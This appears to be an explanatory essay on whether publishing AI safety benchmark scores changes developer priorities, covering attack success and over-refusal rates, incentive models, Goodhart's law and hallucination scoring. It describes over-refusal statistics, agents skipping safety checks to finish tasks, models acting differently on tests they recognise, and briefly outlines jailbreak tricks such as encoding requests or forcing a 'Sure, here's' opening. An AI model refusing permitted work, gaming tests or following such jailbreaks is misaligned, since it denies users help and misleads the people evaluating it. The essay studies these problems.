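# Safety Benchmarks and Performance Benchmarks: Does Measuring Harm Change What AI Developers Prioritise?

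## What safety benchmarks and performance benchmarks measure

An AI benchmark is a standard test for comparing AI models. Performance benchmarks, also called capability benchmarks, measure how well or how fast a model does a task, such as answering exam questions or fixing faulty software. Safety benchmarks measure how often a model causes or assists harm, or how well it resists people who try to make it do so. AI developers advertise their performance scores and compete for the top places in public rankings. Supporters of safety benchmarks hope that publishing harm scores will lead developers to put similar effort into making models safer. Whether that happens depends partly on what the tests measure, and partly on what a company would have to do differently to show that a score had changed its priorities.

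### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark needs a set of test items, a rule for scoring the answers, and a number that sums up the scores. AI researchers often cite a definition by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues, quoted in *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026), which describes a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that together represent some task or ability. A mark of 80% on a set of mathematics questions shows performance on those questions, but saying that it represents mathematical ability is an interpretation. Researchers use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the thing in its name.

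ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, is the classic accuracy test. A model assigns each photograph to a category, and its score is the share it gets right. *Sionna Bench* (2026), a paper about testing software for wireless communications, uses ImageNet to argue that a dataset alone is not a benchmark. ImageNet was also a contest, which provided the comparison between models and the measure of success.

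A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. Branford and Kraft argue that the labs at the top gain praise, downloads, citations and trust, and that these rewards steer research towards whatever the benchmark tests. They do not measure this effect, but some cases fit their argument. According to *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract puzzles. After Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, Yann LeCun, formerly the company's chief AI scientist, told an interviewer that the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results, an effort that did not give users a better model.

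Speed tests need stricter rules, because the easiest way to make a system faster is to let the quality of its work drop. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs a family of speed tests called MLPerf. MLPerf Inference measures how quickly a system can run a finished model, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025). MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a fixed level of quality. In the ImageNet version, which MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* lists among the older tests, the model had to classify 75.90% of images correctly. Testers repeat each run several times, discard the fastest and slowest, and average the rest. Even then, results vary by roughly 2.5% for image tests and 5% for most others.

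In the November 2026 round, Google reported that 8,192 of its Ironwood chips trained a model to the target quality in 1.70 minutes. IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷*, a Chinese news report on the same round, gives Nvidia's best time on that task as 1.38 minutes, with 10,240 chips. Nvidia was faster, but Google used slightly fewer chip-minutes (about 13,900 against 14,100), a difference smaller than the test's own margin of variation. Companies use this kind of ambiguity. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) recounts how Nvidia, AMD and Intel all claimed top spots in an April 2026 MLPerf Inference round, having entered different machines in different scenarios.

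### Families of safety benchmark

Safety scores have the same three parts, but someone must first decide what counts as harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on knowledge and coherence, but it may be less safe, since GPT-2 was too weak to help anyone design a weapon.

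Most of these tests fall into six overlapping families. In the simplest, the harmful-request test, the tester asks for something like instructions for a crime and records whether the model helps. Tests of resistance to attack start from similar requests but disguise them, for example by putting them into a code or adding an ending that tells the model to begin its reply with "Sure, here's". Researchers call such tricks jailbreaks. HarmBench, one of the best-known tests of this kind, reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed in making a model misbehave.

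Bias tests often use templates, in which the tester writes one sentence or question, swaps in the names of different social groups, and checks whether the model's answers change. Honesty tests look for false or misleading statements, including hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. TruthfulQA, for instance, consists of questions about which many people hold false beliefs. Some honesty tests look for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are mistaken.

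Tests for agent misbehaviour are harder to build. An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision. The tester gives it a task and watches for deception, rule-breaking or harm. One example is MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which a model can gain by treating other characters badly. But 143 of the 210 benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues rely on a single prompt and reply, and such tests will miss most of what could go wrong in a long task.

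The last family, dangerous-capability evaluations, tests whether a model could materially help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. A higher score means greater potential for harm. In its September 2026 documentation for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that these models had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released. A company looking for a tool to find holes in its own software could fairly see the same result as a reason to use them.

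Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, and a separate test has to establish what it will do when a member of the public asks. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, the two Claude models are the same underneath, but Fable has classifiers (filters that catch risky requests). A test of the underlying model gives the same result for both, while a test of safeguards could give very different results. A company that makes its model more skilful in general will tend to raise its dangerous-capability scores, and it can respond by adding safeguards or restricting access. These measures leave the score high, so unlike ImageNet, the evaluation doesn't give developers a score to keep improving.

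### Computing an attack success rate and an over-refusal rate

Apart from dangerous-capability benchmarks, the most common safety score is a simple proportion. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms.

Suppose a tester writes a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones that resemble them. "How can I poison my neighbour's dog?" is harmful, and "Which garden plants are poisonous to dogs?" is not. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model helps with. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that it refuses.

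| Invented model | Harmful prompts it helps with | Harmless prompts it refuses | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 10 | 15% | 5% |
| Model B | 12 | 50 | 6% | 25% |
| Refuses everything | 0 | 200 | 0% | 100% |

A leaderboard that ranked models only by attack success rate would give a perfect score to a program that refuses every request. A safety benchmark can prevent this by also reporting the over-refusal rate, which is how often a model refuses harmless requests. MLPerf Training prevents a similar problem by measuring how long a system takes to train a model to a quality target, so a system can't score well by quickly training a poor model.

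The choice between models A and B is less obvious, and the percentages aren't enough to decide it because they leave out how often people send each kind of prompt. Suppose a million real requests include 1,000 harmful ones and 20,000 harmless ones that look similar. Model A would answer 150 of the harmful requests and wrongly refuse 1,000 harmless ones, while model B would answer 60 and wrongly refuse 5,000. Whether 90 fewer harmful answers justify 4,000 more wrong refusals depends on whether the answers concern a rude joke or a nerve agent. Yu and colleagues recommend weighting scores by real-world frequency in roughly this way, but few benchmarks do.

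*Fortress*, a benchmark from the AI data company Scale AI, pairs each of 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. Three AI models judge each reply to a harmful prompt by answering four to seven yes-or-no questions, so a reply can count as partly harmful. Of the 26 models from 2024 and 2025 for which Scale AI tabulated both scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest risk score, 12.96 out of 100, and the highest over-refusal rate, refusing 21.07% of harmless prompts. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, had a risk score of 74.39 and refused only 0.49% of harmless prompts. OpenAI's o3 came close to Claude on risk, at 16.01, and refused harmless prompts about a third as often. Scale AI ranks models by risk score and lists over-refusal beside it, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first despite its over-refusal rate.

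Refusals can also lower a model's performance scores. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards passed some questions to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from *The Batch*'s publisher DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI therefore published two sets of performance scores, one that included the weaker model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. A developer that tightens its safeguards may rank lower on the leaderboards that customers look at.

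A score of zero on the 200 harmful prompts would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. A model with an independent 1.5% chance of helping with each prompt would still get through all of them without a failure about one time in twenty. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out this kind of limit formally and checks eight sets of tests against it. She finds that current benchmarks are large enough to support claims about a model's safety on common harms, but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

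Attack success rates from different testers are often not comparable. Testers may use a person, a program that searches for certain words, or another AI model to judge whether each attack succeeded. They also differ in how many tries they allow. If an attack works one time in twenty, an attacker has a 5% chance of success with one try and about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once with ten independent tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found mismatches like this in well-cited jailbreaking studies, and they argue that many published claims that one system is safer than another rest on such mismatches.

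### Where the scores appear

Developers publish most of their own results in a system card (also called a model card), which accompanies a new model and describes its tests, limits and risks. These cards have grown long, and the one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5, another 2026 model, has sections on the model's hacking ability, whether it could automate AI research, and how it responds to harmful and harmless requests.

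A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which test results trigger which safeguards or delays. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with contributions from over 100 experts, describes the typical framework as a set of if-then commitments, in which the company will take a certain measure if a model crosses a threshold. The system card is one place where outsiders can check whether the company kept these commitments.

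The scores described so far rate models. A company scorecard instead grades the developer on practices such as publishing a safety framework or letting outsiders test its models before release. MLCommons' AILuminate rates individual chat systems, while the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies. The two kinds of rating can disagree, since a careful company can release a model that is easy to attack and a careless one can release a model that happens to score well. Both count as published safety ratings because outsiders can see them and attach them to a name. But a poor model score puts pressure on the engineers who train the model, while a poor company grade mostly puts pressure on executives.

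### Four steps of changed priorities

People who claim that benchmarks change what developers prioritise can have several kinds of change in mind, some of which require much less of developers than others.

The smallest change a developer can make is to publish its scores. Anthropic did this in July 2026 for Claude Opus 5, reporting how the model handled harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. Anyone can verify that a company has published its scores, but publishing takes little effort, and the company can pick tests on which its models score well.

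At the second step, the developer trains the model to improve its score. A better score is weak evidence by itself, because the whole model may have improved without special effort on safety, or the developer may have trained on near-copies of the test items. The developer's own account of its training would be stronger evidence, as would a gain that also appears on similar tests the developer had never seen.

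The third step is to move staff or computing power to safety work. This is a change of priorities in the ordinary sense, because staff and chips assigned to one project are not available to another. It is hard to observe from outside, since companies seldom publish detailed internal budgets.

The fourth and most costly step is to delay a release because of the score, since the company gives up revenue and lets its rivals get ahead. Showing that this happened requires a test result that came before the decision and some reason to think the company would otherwise have released the model on schedule. This step also includes withholding a model from the general public or holding it back until new safeguards are ready.

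A developer does not have to go through the steps in order. It could postpone a model because of a private test whose result it never releases. The measurement would then have changed a decision without being published, so the example would not support the argument for public safety scores.

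## Why a published safety score might shift effort, and why it might not

Researchers justify a new machine-learning method mainly by showing that it beats earlier ones on a shared test, a practice that *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes as the field's "iron rule". If scores steer research this strongly, work that no score covers will tend to get too few people and too little computing power. The counterbalance argument is that publishing harm scores beside performance scores would give developers a reason to work on both.

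The strongest form of the argument is that performance scores can reward harm as well as distract from it. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) points out that the usual tests of AI agents score only the final outcome. An agent that skips a safety check still gets full marks for finishing the task, so a developer who trains for the score will reinforce the shortcut.

### HELM and the race to the top

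The best-known attempt to build a benchmark on this principle came from Stanford University. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that "benchmarks orient AI". Most tests of language models at the time measured accuracy, and anyone interested in toxic language, for example, tested for it on a separate dataset. The Stanford benchmark, HELM, covers 16 uses of a language model, such as answering questions and summarising news. For each use, the researchers tried to measure seven things: accuracy, calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to small changes in the input, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They managed 98 of the 112 possible combinations of use and measure.

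"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" measured accuracy, toxicity and other qualities on the same tasks so that the others would not become "second-class citizens to accuracy". Separate tests are easy to skip, and they can't show whether the model that summarises best also produces the most toxic summaries. The method exposed some weaknesses that accuracy alone would have hidden. One model from Microsoft and Nvidia answered 72.6% of questions about stories correctly, the third-best result, but only 38.9% after the testers made small changes to the text.

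The Stanford group soon gave up this design. In December 2023, Liang, Mai and colleagues' *HELM Lite* introduced a cheaper version that "focuses only on capabilities" and left safety to a separate benchmark. It called the original "quite heavyweight" and dropped the robustness and fairness measures because their results had closely tracked accuracy. Eleven months later, Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs HELM, published *HELM Safety* (2024), which noted that developers were reporting fairly standard capability results, while nothing ensured that anyone tested major models for safety. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, the project stopped adding evaluations to its leaderboards on June 1, 2026. This doesn't show that developers ignored HELM's harm scores. But such scores can only counterbalance capability results if someone keeps paying to produce them, and even the Stanford group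 found the full version too expensive.

Supporters of safety benchmarks often call their aim a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have stronger safeguards. They hope a respected safety ranking would make caution a source of prestige. Anthropic (2026) used the same phrase for one of the hopes behind its safety framework, first published in September 2023. The company reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. The timing is consistent with a race to the top, but Anthropic is judging its own influence, and the other companies may already have been planning frameworks. Adopting a similar policy is also different from competing on a benchmark, where companies would try to beat each other's scores on harm as they do on coding.

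### Who would apply the pressure

A score can change a developer's behaviour only if it reaches someone whose reaction matters to the developer, most obviously business customers. When MLCommons launched its AILuminate safety grades, its president, Peter Mattson, said that companies were putting AI into their products with "no standardized way of evaluating product safety", according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). A bank could use such grades to choose between two chat systems. But it will care most about harms that would embarrass it or hurt its customers, and it has little commercial reason to pay more for a model that is less able to help strangers build weapons.

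Journalists can spread a bad score to people who would never read a system card. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models this using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy strategies that earn more. In the model, developers choose whether to make a safe product at extra cost, and users choose whether to adopt it. Users can pay for careful reporting, which identifies safe and unsafe developers correctly with probability *q*, or rely on careless reporting, which is no better than a coin toss.

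In this model, safety is profitable if the share of users who follow careful reporting, times (2*q* − 1), times the developer's benefit from each adoption, exceeds the extra cost of making the product safe, where *q* is the probability that a report is right. If that cost is a fifth of the benefit, careful reporting must be right more than 60% of the time when all users follow it, and more than 70% of the time when only half do. In simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, safe development also collapses when reports are too unreliable, or when checking or safety costs too much. If every developer were safe, users would gain nothing by checking, and once they stopped, an unsafe developer could profit again.

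Press coverage can change developers' decisions without any benchmark. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues recall that Google adjusted its AI search feature in 2024 after people widely shared an answer suggesting glue as a pizza ingredient. A published table of attack success rates competes for attention with stories like this.

Employees can apply pressure from inside the company. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, notes that valued staff can threaten to leave, and that they are well placed to choose sensible demands and check whether the company meets them. They could cite a public score in internal arguments, but a private test result might work just as well.

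Regulators need something they can write into a rule. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, says that voluntary safety frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Scores may be harder to write into rules. Anthropic says its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade governments and rivals to act, but found that this uncertainty weakened its case.

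Finally, researchers may want a target. A benchmark turns a vague problem such as dishonesty into a number that a graduate student can improve and publish. This could shift effort towards safety even if no customer or journalist looked at the results.

### Rewarding several tasks at once

All these channels raise the reward for doing well on a measured harm. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) considered an employer who pays someone to do several things, some easier to measure than others. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other things the tests missed. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the critics could be right, and that a fixed wage with no bonus can be the best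 contract when some of the work is too hard to measure.

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) adapts this theory to AI benchmarks. In its model, the benchmark's designer publishes a weight for each test item, and a lab responds by working where a given amount of effort raises the weighted total most.

To see how a published safety score might shift effort, suppose a developer has 100 units of effort, perhaps 100 engineers, to divide between improving performance, reducing a harm that a benchmark measures and reducing a harm that no benchmark measures. The reward from each is a weight multiplied by the square root of the effort spent on it, so quadrupling the effort only doubles the reward. The weights stand for the money, praise or relief from criticism that progress brings. The unmeasured harm still has a small weight because some staff will care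 about it.

The developer does best when adding one more engineer to any area would bring the same gain. The gain per unit of extra effort is the weight divided by twice the square root of the effort, so the best split makes effort proportional to the square of the weight. Weights of 3, 1 and 0.5 have squares of 9, 1 and 0.25, so performance gets 9/10.25 of the effort, or about 88 units out of 100.

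| Change | Weights (performance, measured harm, unmeasured harm) | Effort on performance | Effort on measured harm | Effort on unmeasured harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3, 1, 0.5 | 87.8 | 9.8 | 2.4 |
| Measured harm matters more | 3, 2, 0.5 | 67.9 | 30.2 | 1.9 |
| Performance matters less | 2, 1, 0.5 | 76.2 | 19.0 | 4.8 |

If a published score doubles the weight on the measured harm, the effort spent on it triples. Most of the added effort comes from performance, as the counterbalance argument predicts, but effort on the unmeasured harm, already small, falls by 23%.

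Whether it is worth shifting effort from an unmeasured harm to a measured one depends on how serious each harm is. If protection, like reward, grows with the square root of effort, the gain on the measured harm outweighs the loss on the unmeasured one unless the unmeasured harm is more than about 13 times as serious. The benchmark is clearly worth having if both harms are kinds of rude reply, but it could make things worse if it measures rude replies and the unmeasured harm is help with a biological weapon.

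One reply to this objection is that safety work on one harm spills over to others. A filter that blocks one kind of dangerous request, for instance, may catch other kinds. In the example, spillovers would make up for the work lost on the unmeasured harm if just one in every 37 units of effort added to the measured harm also helped with the unmeasured one. The developer might respond by cutting its direct work on the unmeasured harm still further, but spillovers could plausibly be much larger than one in 37.

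Another reply is that the 100 units needn't be fixed. If the developer could hire any number of engineers at a constant price, doubling the weight on the measured harm would raise effort on it from about 10 units to 39 and leave the other two unchanged. Holmstrom and Milgrom get their result by assuming that extra attention to one task makes it harder to give attention to the others. That seems a reasonable assumption for the months before a release, when a company can't quickly add experienced staff or computing power, but a weaker one over several years.

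Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that an employer can encourage a task by reducing the rewards for whatever competes with it. In the last row of the table, lowering the weight on performance from 3 to 2 nearly doubles effort on both harms. In AI, this might mean changing accuracy tests that reward guessing, or customers caring less about small leaderboard differences. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. An AI company could protect a team that works on harms nobody scores, although managers would still have to decide how many people to give it.

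Noisy tests deserve less weight. In Haupt and colleagues' simplest case, the best weight for a test item is its social value multiplied by *x*/(*x* + *rs*), where *x* is how easily the lab can improve on it, *s* is the noise in the result and *r* is the lab's aversion to risk. If *x* and *rs* are equal, the item's weight should be half its social value. This is a problem for safety benchmarks, since some of the harms that matter most are rare and hard to measure reliably. Haupt and colleagues don't resolve this. They estimate social value from workers' preferences about AI and acknowledge that this leaves out harms to public safety.

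### Goodhart's law

In the worked example, effort on the measured harm reduces it. Goodhart's law gives a reason to doubt that this would happen in practice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. The familiar form of the law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea through Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it in 1997.

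*Embedded Agency* takes four mechanisms from earlier work by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, and each could affect a safety score:

- **Regressional:** A score is an imperfect guide to safety, so the top-ranked model probably owes part of its lead to luck.
- **Extremal:** The link between score and safety breaks at the extremes. Among ordinary models, a lower attack success rate may well mean a safer model, but a perfect score may belong to one that refuses everything.
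- **Causal:** The developer changes something that goes along with safety without producing it. If the tester's software looks for apologies, the developer can train the model to apologise before it gives the dangerous answer.
- **Adversarial:** Someone games the measure on purpose, for example by training on near-copies of the test items.

The harm from chasing a score depends on the score's errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a score as the true goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the harm is very mild, but if extreme errors are common enough, higher scores go with worse results among the top scorers. For safety, that would require a few models to score extremely well for reasons that have little to do with being safe.

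Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, accepts much of this but still defends benchmarks. He sets out the Goodhart objection in his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and replies to it in an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Researchers competed on ImageNet for nearly a decade, and although accuracy scores did not carry over to other datasets, the rankings of models did. Researchers also built ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset, from noisy web data. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. Competition made the scores misleading, but researchers could still find the better models.

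This defence is weaker for today's safety scores. Hardt himself says that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to language models tested on many tasks at once. These models may have seen the test material in training, and adding a weak model to a combined ranking can change the order at the top. A correct ranking is also enough to choose the better of two image classifiers, but a company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release needs to know how often it will fail.

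### Rivals in a race

Competition can also reduce the effort developers put into safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams.

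When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, that is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that knowing more about capabilities makes things worse. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with *μ* = 1:

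| Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A performance leaderboard gives rivals roughly the information in the last column, which suggests that performance scores may do some harm by showing each company how close the others are. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) that suggests the opposite. In it, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. The main difference may be that firms which can see each other over time have a chance to reward restraint, whereas the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once.

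The race model also leaves out customers. Suppose buyers can see how safe each team is and reward safety enough to offset half of what the team loses in the race by being safe. In the two-team example with full enmity, each team would choose a safety level of 1, and the chance of disaster would fall from 50% to zero. This is the most favourable case for a published score. It requires buyers to reward real safety and their money to matter to the teams as much as winning.

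People in experiments seem to respond to their place in a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether players' unsafe choices depended on the level of risk, their own taste for risk or the state of the competition, and found that falling behind was the main driver. If companies behave the same way, a safety score will have the least influence on those that are trailing. Companies already consider each other's conduct in their safety rules. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

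### Looking safe to outsiders

Redwood Research's post raises a different problem, which would exist even for a developer with no rivals. People who work on AI safety often assume that a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, its "safety budget", and will use that budget wherever it adds the most protection. Redwood Research calls this the safety-usefulness tradeoff model and argues that it fits some situations much better than others.

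A published safety score works well for a developer that shares safety advocates' beliefs but has to hurry because of a competitor. That company wants to reduce risk as cheaply as possible, and better information helps it choose how. A score also works when knowledgeable employees bargain with the company, because they can pick the measures that matter most. It does not work well when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities, such as the public, regulators or poorly informed staff. The company then has reason to choose the cheapest measures that satisfy them, which may do little for safety. Redwood Research calls the worst result "safety theater".

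A safety leaderboard creates this kind of pressure, since most of its readers can't judge how good the tests are. If the ranking covers insults and leaves out sabotage by AI agents, a company that wants to look safe will work on reducing insults. The multi-task example predicts the same result, but here the cause is what the audience believes, so adding more tests won't fix it unless the audience cares about the right ones.

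The most promising reply comes from the post itself. It suggests strengthening a company's motive to reduce risk, or at least to appear to, and then steering that motive towards useful work. It also suggests asking for particular measures that are politically feasible, which depends partly on how easy they are to understand and verify. A good benchmark could help with both. It would give people who can't judge a model themselves something specific to demand, and if outsiders chose the test items and kept them secret, the easiest way to look safe might be to become safer. This defence depends on someone who understands the risks designing a good benchmark.

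### What each claim predicts

Almost all of these claims could be true if a developer's published safety score improved. They differ in their predictions about harms the score doesn't cover, results on unfamiliar tests, and the developer's staffing and release dates.

| Claim | What we should observe if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Published scores act as a counterbalance | After a harm score appears, the developer moves people or computing power to that harm, or delays a release | Developers publish scores and change little else |
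| Measured tasks crowd out unmeasured ones | Improvement stays within the audited task, while similar harms without a score stall or get worse | Unscored harms improve about as much as scored ones |
| Goodhart's law weakens the score | Published scores improve much more than results on new tests that the developer has not seen | Gains and rankings hold up on new tests |
| Racing cuts safety effort | Companies shorten testing or loosen safeguards when a rival pulls ahead, especially if they are trailing | Trailing companies keep the same safeguards and timetable |
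| Outside pressure rewards looking safe | Effort follows the harms that the audience knows about, however minor | Companies spend heavily on severe harms that outsiders can't check |

If the counterbalance claim is right, similar developers without a published score should also change less over the same period.

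## Hallucination: adding a safety score versus changing the accuracy score

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep making things up partly because the accuracy tests on which developers compete give no credit for answering "I don't know". They think a few extra hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many tests that reward guessing, so testers should change how they score the main accuracy tests instead. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which competes on those tests.

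### Why accuracy tests reward guessing

Some false statements come from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Unlike spelling, a private person's birthday follows no pattern that the model could learn. In a simplified mathematical setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but they think the tests hinder this.

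Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and saying "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing is never worse, however unsure the model is. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the model does better by abstaining.

The same reasoning gives the penalty for any confidence threshold. If the model is right with probability *p* and a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess scores *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average. For models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident, a guess should score zero on average at *p* = *t*, which gives *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, 75% needs 3, and 90% needs 9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives 2 for the 75% threshold.) With a penalty of 9, even a model that is 80% confident should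 not answer, because a guess would score −1 on average.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each question, as some school exams do. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they checked mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded rubric, which may give an honest "I don't know" a lower mark than a fair answer containing false claims.

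The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher on a benchmark. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered almost everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older model is slightly more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −51 and the newer one scores −4. A program that always replied "I don't know" would beat both with a score of zero.

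### Whether extra hallucination tests could be enough

OpenAI writes that a good hallucination test "has little effect" against hundreds of accuracy tests. The effect depends on how much weight developers give each test. Suppose a model can answer 60 of every 100 questions and has a 30% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Guessing adds 12 points to its score on an accuracy test. On a hallucination test that deducts a point for each error, guessing lowers its score by 16 points, because it gets 12 more answers right and 28 wrong. A developer who averages nine accuracy tests and one hallucination test will still want the model to guess, since that raises the average by 9.2 points.

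If every test had equal weight, it would take seven hallucination tests to outweigh the nine accuracy tests. One would be enough if customers cared about it seven times as much as about any other test, or if it deducted five points for each error. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that hallucination tests have had limited uptake among AI developers, which makes such a heavy weight unlikely, though demand for the tests could change.

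The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way on every test. A model that can tell the tests apart could, when unsure, guess on the accuracy tests and decline to answer on the hallucination test, and so score well on both. Users would then get whichever behaviour the developer had chosen for them, and could not tell which from either score.

### What happens when the scoring changes

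*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), a later version of the argument, adds an experiment that applies a simple technique for reducing hallucination to four leading models. Each model answers a SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they do and abstains otherwise. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

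| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut errors in all four models, by two-thirds in three of them, but it also lowered their accuracy by 3 to 13 points. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the researchers deducted a point for each error, all four models scored higher with the check, even though nobody had told the models about the deduction.

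Stating the rule in the question helped when the tester wants plain accuracy, the one case that a penalty can't fix. The researchers told the models that only correct answers would earn credit, and the double-checking technique raised accuracy by one or two points. The gain came from a different use of the technique, because at this setting the model never abstained and used its two attempts to pick the better answer.

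The experiment shows which scores would favour a safer model, but not that any developer rejected such a technique because of an accuracy score. OpenAI concedes in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain from every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose but were still overconfident, a problem that better scoring alone can't solve.

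Kalai and colleagues raise the main objection to their own remedy, which is that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. A model can learn to be careful when a question mentions penalties and remain careless the rest of the time. Such wording strongly affected Claude Opus 4.5, whose accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when the question said that only correct answers counted. Tests that leave the scoring rule unstated are closer to ordinary use, but the tester must then decide how bad each error is. An invented acronym, for example, matters less than an invented weight limit for a lift.

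The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a commentary on the 2025 paper, says the diagnosis "isn't new". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that penalties for errors have a long history, and present the stated rule and its use in mainstream tests as their contribution.

### AA-Omniscience

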